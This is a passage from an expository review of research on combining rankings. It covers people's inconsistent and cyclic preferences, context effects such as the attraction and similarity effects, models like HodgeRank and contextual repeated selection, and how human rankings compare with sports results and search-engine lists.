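The improvement was very uneven, though. The chains gave a better Borda ranking on 11 of the 17 tasks, an equally good one on two and a worse one on four. More than two thirds of the total gain came from two tasks, the Super Bowl and the ten commandments. Few students know either order, so a student who does can help everyone later in the chain. On the other 15 tasks, the average distance fell only from 6.7 to 6.3. Each task also had only one chain, so a single knowledgeable student could make a large difference to the result. Everyone did the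 independent tasks first, which may have given them useful practice.

Ordering books by publication date was one of the tasks where results got worse, with the Borda distance rising from 5 to 7. Some of the books, such as the first Harry Potter, had also become films. Miller and Steyvers think that some students used the films' dates and others the books', so they kept undoing each other's corrections.

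No chain ended with the correct order, although in seven tasks at least one student had it exactly right before later students changed it. Combining all the orders in a chain is therefore safer than using the last one. But a model that infers skill from agreement would be misleading here. Students in a chain agree partly because each started from the previous student's answer, so for many of them the model would count copied knowledge as skill.

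## People who contradict themselves

A person can contradict themselves by reversing a judgment, picking A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, or by making a cycle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, perhaps without ever reversing an answer. A majority cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, can arise even when every voter has a consistent ranking. An analyst can average out reversals by asking again, but if a person's preferences really are cyclic, no ranking describes them.

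People commonly reverse their choices when asked the same question again. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) reports data from 327 people who chose between the gambles in each of ten pairs twice. Between 7 and 22 percent of them changed their answer, depending on the pair. The rate was 20 to 22 percent for gambles with similar prizes and odds, and lower for the rest. If people have a fixed preference and give the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time, they reverse with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 22 percent then means that about one answer in eight is wrong. People also differed a lot in reliability, and 183 of the 327 reversed at most one of their ten choices.

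Reversals can produce cycles by accident. Suppose someone's true order is A, B, C and each comparison has a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. The three answers will then form a cycle about 11 percent of the time. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic preference.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Because answers vary, researchers usually define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose someone chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that the person choose A over C at least 50 percent of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 70 percent, the larger of the two figures.

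Models with equal noise, such as Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V, always satisfy the strong form, but the normal random utility model can violate it. This happens in the earlier example of A, B and the widely spread U if U's mean is lowered from 0 to −0.1. A still beats B 92 percent of the time and B now beats U 52 percent of the time, but A beats U only 70 percent of the time, while the strong form requires at least 92 percent.

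This example has no cycle, because all three majorities agree with the order A B U. So a failure of the strong form may show only that the noise is unequal. A failure of the weak form is harder to explain away, because no random utility model with normal noise allows it.

### Counting circular triads

The oldest measure of inconsistency comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*. If one person compares every pair of items once, a *circular triad* is a set of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. There is no need to check every set of three, because the number of wins for each item is enough:

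circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items

where n is the number of items and w is an item's number of wins. The first term counts all the sets of three. In a set without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets. With five items there are ten sets. Wins of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give no circular triads, while two wins for every item give five, the maximum. Someone who guesses makes a quarter of the sets circular on average.

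The number of times a person contradicts themselves seems to reflect something lasting about them. In *Paired comparisons intransitivity*, Hendel tested school pupils twice, two years apart. Their inconsistency scores on the two tests correlated at 0.34 in a group of 235 and 0.44 in an older group of 175. *Intransitivity on paired comparisons instruments*, which used questionnaires about work, partners and food, also linked inconsistency to individual differences.

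But the number of circular triads is a poor measure of how far someone's answers are from a consistent ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example with items numbered 0 to 101, where a person always prefers the larger number, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circular triad, while preferring 0 to 101 creates a hundred, yet in both cases changing that one answer would remove every cycle.

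### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It begins with a sensible-looking rule that produces cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so when two candidates' IQs differ by three points or fewer, she chooses the more experienced one. Suppose A has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. She prefers A to B and B to C because the first of each pair has more experience, but she prefers C to A because C's IQ is six points higher.

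Tversky built five gambles to encourage this kind of thinking. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a probability 1/24 higher, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The students saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as sectors of a disc. Tversky expected some students to overlook the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e.

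Tversky gave eighteen Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

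In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again kept only the students whose early answers fitted the pattern, 15 of 36. In their later choices, 31 percent of the sets of three were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected under weak stochastic transitivity. None of these students had noticed the cycles in their choices. A few emphatically denied that such cycles were possible and asked to see the record.

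Whether people showed cycles depended heavily on the options. In a separate test of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability. He designed the experiments to find out whether reliable cycles can occur, and they provide little evidence of how often people have them in ordinary life.

### Variable preferences or cyclic ones

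Tversky treated a violation of weak stochastic transitivity as proof that the person's preferences were cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues object that one person's answers, collected over time, can behave like the votes of a group. They imagine an adviser who meets a student at one of three places on campus, A, B or C, and always picks the one closest to where she has just taught. She ranks them A B C on Mondays, B C A on Wednesdays and C A B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she has a consistent ranking every day.

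They therefore test a different condition. If every answer comes from some ranking, then whenever C is above A, either B is above A or C is above B. It follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is called the *triangle inequality*. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the adviser with a coworker who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 70 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce those numbers, because any mixture that matched the first two would place A above C at least 80 percent of the time.

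| Case | A over B | B over C (or U) | A over C (or U) | Weak form | Strong form | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Colleague | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Unequal noise | 92% | 52% | 70% | Holds | Fails | Holds |

For up to five items, a set of choice probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when every triangle inequality holds. In Tversky's gambles experiment, six of the eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one student did so by a statistically significant amount. The student described above chose a over d 45 percent of the time and d over e 85 percent of the time. A mixture of rankings would then require choosing a over e at least 30 percent of the time, but the student did so only 15 percent of the time. With only 20 answers per pair, a discrepancy this large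 could be chance, and the test of all the inequalities together gave a p-value of 0.34.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student compared every pair of gambles 20 times within each of three sets of five. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5 percent level. In simulations, the test rejected about 77 percent of a wide range of randomly chosen alternatives, so it can detect many kinds of violation.

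But a good fit doesn't show that each answer came from a ranking. Birnbaum illustrates this with two hypothetical people who both answer the same three questions in each of a hundred rounds.

| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A B C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C A B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B C A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

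Both people choose A over B 66 percent of the time, and their percentages for the other pairs differ by only one point. Both sets of percentages satisfy the triangle inequality. But the first person is consistent in every round and the second in none. An analyst can see this difference only by keeping each round's answers together, and Tversky's surviving data contain only the totals.

Birnbaum also objects that the mixture model does not allow for mistakes. His alternative assumes that people have fixed preferences within a round but sometimes answer wrongly. An analyst who asks each question twice per round can estimate the error rates from how often people change their answers, then check whether cycles occur more often than errors would explain. In the study of 327 people, this method gave an estimate that about 1 percent had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles examined.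 Of the 183 most reliable people, 77 percent had the same transitive order and another 9 percent had the reverse order.

So the two sides largely agree about how rare cycles are and mainly dispute independence. The test by Regenwetter and colleagues treats a person's 20 answers about a pair as independent random draws. But Birnbaum found in the same data that 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds close together, as expected if preferences drift. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, respond that Birnbaum's later tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that those tests' results don't replicate within the same person.

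Some cycles may still reflect preferences that are truly cyclic. One student in the 2011 experiment passed the triangle test but gave the same four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 rounds. As Tversky predicted, the student took the larger prize in each neighbouring pair and the better odds between the two extremes. If each choice followed a ranking drawn independently from a fixed mixture, such a cycle should appear in at most 32 percent of rounds. But there were 18 students and five ways to choose four gambles, so one such result could be due to chance.

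In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. The adviser example shows that such violations don't prove cyclic preference. Their predictability is stronger evidence for it, because there is no obvious reason why preferences that merely vary would produce violations in the direction that Tversky's rule implies.

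The strongest recent evidence for cycles comes from a different kind of gamble. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 dollars for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. All three pay $5 on average. If the draws are independent, A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger amount will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries inspired by this paradox. After considering explanations based on random but transitive choice, they still found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choices. A later reanalysis that allowed for errors generally supported their findings.

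Cycles are possible but seem uncommon unless someone designs the options to produce them. For most lists, a ranking with errors, or one that changes over time, describes one person's judgments reasonably well. Cycles are most likely when items differ on several attributes and neighbouring items differ only slightly on the most important one.

### What a full ranking hides

A person who has to rank A, B and C can't express a cycle. The employer with the three candidates would have to overrule one of her own preferences. Her ranking would look consistent, but it might depend on the order in which she compared the candidates. If she first compares A with B and then the winner with C, C comes first. If she first compares B with C and then the winner with A, A comes first.

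This limits what the data sets used so far can show. The 5,000 people in the sushi survey gave full rankings, as did the Mechanical Turk workers who ranked puzzles and dots. A full ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the same person might have contradicted themselves when comparing the items in pairs.

Carelessness is also harder to detect in a ranking than in pairwise comparisons. Ten items contain 120 sets of three, and someone who guesses in all 45 pairwise comparisons will produce about 30 circular triads, so an analyst can spot the problem from those answers alone. A ranking cannot contain circular triads, so to detect someone who guessed, the analyst would need a second ranking from the same person, rankings from other people, or the true order.

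Pairwise questions can make people look less consistent than they are, though. Most experiments on transitivity force a choice, so someone who doesn't care which of three similar items they get must answer at random and will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference.

### Separating a ranking from its cycles

An analyst with pairwise data can measure how much of it fits one ranking. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method for this, now known as HodgeRank. It starts with a margin for every pair, such as the share who prefer A to B minus the share who prefer B to A. It then finds the scores whose differences come closest to those margins, by minimising the sum of

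(number of comparisons) × (s(A) − s(B) − margin of A over B)²

over all the pairs that people compared. What the scores can't reproduce is the cyclic remainder.

Suppose 80 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C and 55 percent prefer C to A, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The margins are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If each margin were a difference between two scores, the three would add up to zero, because going from A to B to C and back to A returns to the starting score. They add up to 1.2 instead, and the method assigns a third of this excess to each pair.

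| Pair | Observed margin | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The ranking is A, B, C, with A 0.2 above B and B 0.1 above C. The squares of the observed margins add up to 0.62, of which the ranking accounts for 0.14 and the cycle for 0.48. The cycle therefore accounts for 77 percent of the total, and the ranking is a poor summary of these preferences. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the part that the ranking leaves unexplained a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

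When people have compared every pair equally often, HodgeRank gives the same order as the Borda count. The cyclic part adds 0.4 to each item's total in one comparison and subtracts 0.4 in the other, so it cancels out. Saari argued that balanced groups of votes should cancel in a similar way. Unlike the Borda count, HodgeRank also works when many pairs are missing, and it is far easier to compute than the Kemeny order.

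The remainder can be large even when there is no cycle. In the example with unequal noise, about 9 percent of the pattern counts as cyclic even though the majorities form an order. If one person's answers are coded as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a consistent ranking of three items leaves a remainder of 11 percent, and one of ten items leaves 27 percent. Coding the margins of pooled data as log-odds removes the remainder when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, but not when the noise is unequal.

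Where the remainder lies can also be informative. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who can't agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency then lies in small cycles among similar items, and the ranking is reliable for items that are far apart. When many pairs are missing, there can also be longer cycles that checking items three at a time won't reveal.

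The remainder in pooled data can come from individuals with cyclic preferences or from consistent people who disagree with each other. To distinguish these causes, the analyst can apply the method to each person's comparisons separately. If each person's remainder is close to that of a perfect ranking but the pooled data contain a strong cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between people.

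## When the order depends on what else is on the list

A person whose rankings are transitive may still put A above B on one list and B above A on another. When the other items on the list change how two items compare, this is called a *context effect*. The standard models mostly rule out such effects. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom that the odds of choosing A rather than B are the same whatever else is available. Under this axiom, someone who picks A twice as often as B from a pair should also pick A twice as often as B from a list of ten.

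In the Plackett-Luce model, Luce's axiom applies to every pick in a ranking. A judge who has placed seven of ten items chooses among the last three as if those three were the whole list. The axiom also lets an analyst predict choices that nobody has observed. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives an example in which people offered a, b and c choose a 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each. If the axiom holds, people offered only a and b will choose a eight times out of nine, but if it doesn't, they might even choose b more often than a.

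### Three ways in which the axiom fails

Suppose a guest is equally likely to choose coffee or tea, and a waiter then adds a second, identical cup of coffee. Under Luce's axiom, all three cups now have the same chance, so the chance of tea falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It would make more sense for tea to stay at 1/2 and for the two coffees to share the other half. In 1972, Tversky demonstrated such failures of the axiom, which are examples of the *similarity effect*, in which a new item takes more support from similar items than from others.

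*Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) summarises Tversky's explanation, which was that people choose by elimination. They pick a feature at random, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. Half the time, the guest picks a feature that only tea has and discards both coffees. Otherwise, the guest discards tea and takes either coffee.

Another, simpler explanation for the similarity effect is that half the guests may always prefer tea to coffee and the other half the reverse, however many coffees are on the list. The effect is therefore evidence against Plackett-Luce, but not against fixed tastes.

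The *compromise effect*, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989, is harder to reconcile with fixed tastes. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People offered only the low and medium cameras split about evenly between them. When the high camera was also offered, about half chose the medium one and a quarter chose each of the others. Fixed tastes could produce these figures only if the quarter who chose the high camera would otherwise have chosen the low one. But the medium camera is a more plausible second choice for people who want the best one.

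In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto reported the *attraction effect*, which no set of fixed tastes can produce. Suppose shoppers are torn between a cheap, mediocre toaster and an expensive, good one. The shop adds a third toaster (the decoy) that costs as much as the good one but is slightly worse. Almost nobody buys the decoy, but more people now buy the good toaster (the target) instead of the cheap one (the competitor).

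This violates *regularity*, a weaker condition than Luce's axiom. Under regularity, adding an item can't raise the chance of choosing any item already there. If everyone has a fixed ranking, a new item can only take first places away from the others. For the same reason, every random utility model satisfies regularity. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) recounts Luce's observation that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated. The 1982 experiments produced data that violated it.

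### Disputes over the attraction effect

Landry and Webb (2019) note in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* that researchers have found context effects in field data as well as in the laboratory. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports an experiment in which participants chose between gambles. They chose the decoys in only 2 percent of attraction trials, but the decoys still influenced their choices between the other gambles. The compromise effect was weaker. According to Rath and colleagues, the attraction effect has also been found in cats, hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, so it isn't unique to human judges.

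In 2013 Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues demonstrated the effect in perception by having people judge the areas of rectangles. This matters for rank aggregation because areas have a true order, so a decoy could push every judge towards the same mistake.

Other experiments have found no effect. *The Limits of Attraction* points out that most studies describe the options with numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. The effect typically disappeared when people instead tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. The paper mentions only five studies that found it with options that weren't highly stylised. A later experiment with films found an effect of precisely zero. In perception experiments, rectangles in a row produced the usual effect, but some experiments with rectangles in a triangle produced the reverse.

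Rath and colleagues think many of these experiments lacked a proper decoy. A decoy has to be clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. In the film experiment, people had rated the decoys at least three points lower than both other films on a seven-point scale, so the decoys gave the target no special advantage.

To test this idea, the researchers designed star-like shapes and asked students which one would need the least sand to fill it out to a square. When students saw two shapes at a time, they were 18 percentage points more accurate at comparing the decoy with the target than at comparing it with the competitor. For rectangles, the difference was only 8.5 points. When all three shapes were arranged in a triangle, the stars produced an attraction effect but the rectangles did not.

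The effect for stars was small. When students chose either the target or the competitor, they chose the target 53.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. A shape's share was therefore about seven percentage points higher when the decoy favoured it than when the decoy favoured its rival. The analysis included 42 students, after the experiment lost another 11 to a technical fault, and Rath and colleagues hadn't registered their plan in advance. Their explanation of the film result is plausible, but they didn't test it with films.

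Effects of this size are easy to mismeasure. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, warn that a common measure, which pools choices from two versions of the test, can mislead. Suppose people prefer X to Y by three to one whatever the decoy. With a decoy meant to favour X, 75 people choose X and 25 choose Y. With a decoy meant to favour Y, 20 people choose the decoy, 60 choose X and 20 choose Y. Excluding the decoy choices, the pooled share for the target (the option the decoy is meant to favour) is 95 out of 180, or 53 percent, although there is no context effect. Averaging the shares from the two versions, as Rath and colleagues did, gives the correct 50 percent.

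The attraction effect probably exists, but it seems to occur only when options are easy to compare feature by feature. It may matter little when people rank things they have tasted or watched. Lists with several similar items are much more common, so the similarity effect is probably the bigger problem in practice.

### An interaction for every pair

Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2020), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, propose a model that allows for all three effects, called *contextual repeated selection*. As in Plackett-Luce, the judge repeatedly picks from a shrinking list with chances proportional to weights. But an item's weight now depends on what is left:

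weight of x = exp(sum of u(x, z) over every other item z still on the list)

The number u(x, z) measures how much the presence of z helps or hurts x. If each z has the same effect on every other item, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce.

Suppose A and A′ are near-copies and B is a different item. A and A′ each have an interaction of −0.69 with the other, and all other interactions are zero. When A and A′ are compared directly, each has weight exp(−0.69), or about 1/2, so they tie. B also ties with each of them, because both items in those pairs have weight 1. When all three are available, A and A′ each have weight 1/2 and B has weight 1, so B comes first about half the time. Under Plackett-Luce, three items that tie in every pair must each come first a third of the time.

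The table compares the rankings these models predict with those of a population in which half the people always prefer B and half always prefer the other two.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Contextual model | Fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A A′ | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B A′ A | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A B A′ | 1/6 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A′ B A | 1/6 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A A′ B | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A′ A B | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

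The last two columns have the same first choices and differ only in the lower places. With fixed tastes, B and A tie by majority and on Borda points. In the contextual model, B is above A in 5/8 of the rankings, and Borda and Kemeny both put B first, although people who compared only A and B would be evenly divided. The three-item rankings do hint at this even split, since A and B are equally likely to come second when A′ comes first, even though B comes first twice as often as A overall. But Borda and Kemeny use only the totals for each pair, which don't show this pattern.

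The interactions describe context effects without explaining them. An interaction of −0.69 between the low and high cameras would reproduce Tversky and Simonson's result if the other pairs of cameras also tied. So the same value can arise whether two items are nearly identical or opposite extremes. A positive interaction produces the attraction effect. If the decoy adds 0.4 to the target and nothing to the competitor, the target's share rises from 50 to about 60 percent.

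Adding up the effects of pairs can also give wrong results on longer lists. B's share of first places is 50 percent with two near-copies of A and should presumably stay there as more are added, but it rises to 57 percent with three and 67 percent with four. In the 2019 paper that introduced the model for single choices, Seshadri and colleagues defend the sum as a decent approximation for small sets of options.

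That paper also uses the model to test Luce's axiom, by checking whether the interactions improve the fit by more than chance would. In simulations where the axiom held, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5 percent of the time. The test strongly rejected the axiom for two widely used sets of real choices. The axiom was especially unsuitable for a task in which people saw three items and picked the one least like the other two, since that choice depends on the other items by definition.

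### Party slates in Irish elections

Voters in Irish elections rank as many candidates as they like. Seshadri and colleagues fitted both models to 2002 ballots from three constituencies and tested them on ballots they had held back. The last column shows the probability the contextual model gave a typical held-back ballot, divided by the probability the other model gave it.

| Constituency | Candidates | Ballots | Improvement over Plackett-Luce |
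|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin North | 12 | 43,942 | 2.2 times |
| Dublin West | 9 | 29,988 | 1.6 times |
| Meath | 14 | 64,081 | 2.5 times |

The contextual model and Plackett-Luce predicted first choices about equally well, but the contextual model was better at predicting the choices just below first place. The third choice was also easier to predict than the fourth, even though voters had one more candidate to choose from when making it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Once a voter has picked one candidate from a party, the others from that party become likely next choices. The contextual model can learn this pattern from which candidates are missing from the remaining list, whereas Plackett-Luce keeps the odds between any two remaining candidates the same, whoever has already been picked.

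A loyal voter who votes for a party slate may have a fixed ranking with the party's candidates at the top, and would rank any two candidates the same way on a shorter ballot. The election results therefore show that Plackett-Luce is too simple for a divided electorate, but they don't show a context effect in the psychological sense, where adding a third candidate changes how a voter ranks the other two.

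For Meath's 14 candidates, the full contextual model has 181 free parameters, compared with 13 for Plackett-Luce. To reduce the number, Seshadri and colleagues give each candidate two short lists of numbers, one for how the others affect that candidate and one for how that candidate affects the others, and calculate each interaction from these lists. With one number in each list, the model assigned a typical Meath ballot only 1.3 times the probability that Plackett-Luce did. Four numbers per list gave nearly all the improvement that eight did.

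The model also needs more data. If the number of items doubles, Plackett-Luce needs about twice as many rankings to keep the same total squared error in its scores. In simulations, the full contextual model needed about four times as many. The best guarantee that Seshadri and colleagues could prove would require 128 times as many, but they attribute the gap to weaknesses in their proof.

Interactions can't be estimated from lists that all have the same length, so no number of pairwise comparisons is enough on its own. Full rankings of three or more items avoid this problem because each pick shortens the list of remaining items.

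### Best first, worst first or one at a time

A judge can make a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining item or by repeatedly eliminating the worst. Luce proved that if both procedures follow his axiom, they give the same probabilities for rankings of three or more items only when every order is equally likely.

The combined ranking can depend on whether a model assumes that judges choose the best item first or eliminate the worst first. In the five-judge example, where three judges say A B C and two say B C A, the Plackett-Luce model assumes they choose the best first, and it puts B first. If they are assumed to eliminate the worst first, the best-fitting chances of going out first are 68 percent for C, 18 percent for B and 14 percent for A, so the order is A B C. The Mallows model avoids this problem because it has the same form in both directions. The normal random utility model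 also avoids it because its noise is symmetrical, unlike the Gumbel noise in the Plackett-Luce model.

Ragain and Ugander compared the two procedures on real rankings. For the 5,000 sushi rankings, the worst-first version of Plackett-Luce made a typical new ranking about 12 percent more probable than the usual version did. This might be because people find it easier to say which sushi they dislike, although the difference almost vanished in the most flexible contextual models. For the Irish ballots, the usual version did better, but that comparison was less fair because the worst-first version treated every possible set of listed candidates as equally likely. A slightly better fit is also weak evidence about how people decided on their rankings.

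People may also sort items by insertion, taking them one at a time and placing each among those already sorted, as many card players do with a hand of cards. Christophe Biernacki and Julien Jacques based their 2013 Insertion Sorting Rank model on this idea. *Application of lower quantiles for complete lattices to ranking data* (Schollmeyer, 2017) uses the model as one of two test cases for a new way of checking how well ranking models fit.

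With insertion, the order in which items arrive can affect the result. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each comparison is right 80 percent of the time. The judge compares each new item with the top of the sorted list first, then moves down until the new item wins.

| Order of arrival | A comes first | B comes first | C comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| C, then B, then A | 80% | 16% | 4% |

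An item that arrives last needs to win only one comparison to take first place, while an item that arrives at the start has to win two. C, the worst item, is therefore five times as likely to rank first when it arrives last as when it arrives at the start. If all the judges see the items in the same order, they will share this bias, and a larger panel won't remove it.

The position of items on a screen can matter too. In another experiment by Rath and colleagues, 42 students compared pairs of rectangles and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7. They rated comparing the decoy with the target 0.71 points easier than comparing it with the competitor when the rectangles were side by side, but only 0.41 points easier when they were diagonal. This may be why rectangles in a row produce an attraction effect more reliably than rectangles in a triangle.

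Long lists add another difficulty because people often don't finish them. Many of the Irish voters ranked only a few candidates and very few ranked them all, so the fitted interactions mostly describe the top of the ballot. Boehmer and colleagues also showed that an analyst can't safely apply a Mallows noise level from short lists to long ones.

Showing each judge the items in a different random order, as Mao and colleagues did with the puzzles and dots, stops any item from gaining an advantage from its place in the queue. It doesn't make any single ranking more accurate. In the insertion example, A would come first 69 percent of the time, B 21 percent and C 9 percent, but more judges could average out the remaining errors.

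## How human orderings compare with sports results and search lists

Mao and colleagues suspected that rankings made by people differ from other ranking data. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing human rankings with sports results and lists from search engines.

| | People's rankings | Sports results | Search lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why rankings differ | Taste, error, mood, the other items | Form, luck, conditions, opponents | Different formulas and collections of pages |
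| True order | For facts, but not for tastes | Underlying strength, if it is stable | Depends on what the searcher wants |
| Typical size | Many judges, few items | Dozens of races, dozens of competitors or more | Few engines, very many pages |
| Missing items | Disliked, unknown or never seen | Didn't enter or didn't finish | Below the cut-off or not in the index |
| Threats to independence | Shared misconceptions, copying | Crashes, injuries, the same cars all season | Shared methods, spam |

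### Events, opinions and formulas

A match result records what happened, so it can't be mistaken in the way an opinion can. If a slow car wins because the leaders crash, the finishing order is still correct. The random part of a racing model represents luck, weather and form rather than a judge's odd tastes or poor eyesight. Fairness isn't a concern either, because no one is wronged when a season's ranking contradicts the result of one race, whereas a combined ranking of voters can leave some of them worse off. The argument for the Kemeny rule as a compromise therefore doesn't apply here, which leaves only the argument for it as an estimate.

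It is less clear what a combined ranking estimates for sports results than for people's rankings of cities by population. A driver's underlying strength cannot be observed directly, and it may change during the season. If results depend on how two players' styles match up, there may be no single order of strength.

A search engine's ranking resembles an opinion, but a formula produces it. Repeating a query on the same engine usually returns much the same list, so most of the variation is between engines. Whether a list is right depends on the searcher, since someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal.

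### Size, gaps and spam

The sushi survey has 500 times as many rankings as kinds of sushi. The 2002 NASCAR data that Seshadri and colleagues use cover 35 races and 74 drivers, or about one race for every two drivers. A sports data set can therefore seem to fit a simple model only because it is too small to reveal a poor fit.

Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 sets of rankings from sports, music charts, university league tables and similar sources. They wanted data unlike those in PrefLib, where most sets record preferences that people stated directly. Such sets usually have few items or many gaps and ties. Only 165 of the 701 sets then in PrefLib had at least ten items and not too many ties. The average Tour de France in Boehmer and Schaar's collection, by contrast, has 21 stages and 176 riders.

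Where new items land when a list gets longer also depends on the source. When a search engine returns twenty pages instead of ten, the new ones rank below all the others, whereas a driver added to a race could finish anywhere. Boehmer and colleagues explain that a Mallows model with fixed noise behaves like the search engine, because lengthening the list amounts to adding an item at the bottom of the central order. In their preferred version of the model, which fixes the expected share of reversed pairs, lengthening the list is closer to adding an item of random quality.

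Missing items are harder to interpret in sports results than in election ballots. A voter who stops after three candidates probably likes the others less, but a driver missing from the results may have stayed at home or may have crashed while leading. Boehmer and Schaar avoid guessing by deleting items and rankings until every remaining ranking covers every remaining item. This leaves a smaller and less typical sample. For Spotify's daily charts, with one ranking per country, the average number of songs falls from 248 to 21. The remaining songs are popular almost everywhere, so countries will seem to agree more than they do.

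Independence is not guaranteed in human orderings, sports results or search lists. In a car race, a crash can eliminate several cars at once, which violates the usual assumption that each item's noise is independent. With search engines, the main worry is spam. If a majority of engines place every good page above a spam page, a combined order that respects those majorities will rank the spam page below all the good ones.

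The exact Kemeny order would do this but takes too long to find, so Dwork and colleagues proposed a shortcut called *local Kemenization*. It starts from any quick combined order and swaps two neighbours whenever a majority prefers the lower one. In the five-judge example, the Borda order is B A C. Three judges prefer A to B, so those two change places, giving A B C. All five prefer B to C, so the procedure stops. Each swap reduces the total Kendall tau distance, so the procedure must eventually stop, although with majority cycles it may stop before reaching the Kemeny order. It still keeps spam at the bottom as long as most engines rank it there. If the engines use similar formulas, one trick could push spam up most of their rankings, and the combined order would then promote it too.

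### Rankings that fit more than one category

American media outlets publish weekly "power rankings" of college teams. These are opinions based on win–loss records, points margins and the strength of each team's opponents. The teams arguably have a true order of strength, but everyone who ranks them has seen the same surprising results, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Boehmer and Schaar group the football rankings by week, which shows disagreement between outlets, and by season, which shows how one outlet revises its ranking over time, often for good reason.

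Alimohammadi and Asgari fitted their Mallows model, in which the distance is learned, to power rankings of ten football teams and ten basketball teams, and to the sushi rankings. The learned exponent α was about 0.44 for football and 1.10 for basketball. They take the lower figure as a sign that weak teams beat strong ones more often in football. But power rankings record experts' opinions rather than match results, so a low α could equally mean that football experts sometimes disagree wildly about a team, or that they revise their views sharply during a season. The estimate for sushi was 0.76, between the two sports, but it varied so much between trials that it is compatible with either sport's value.

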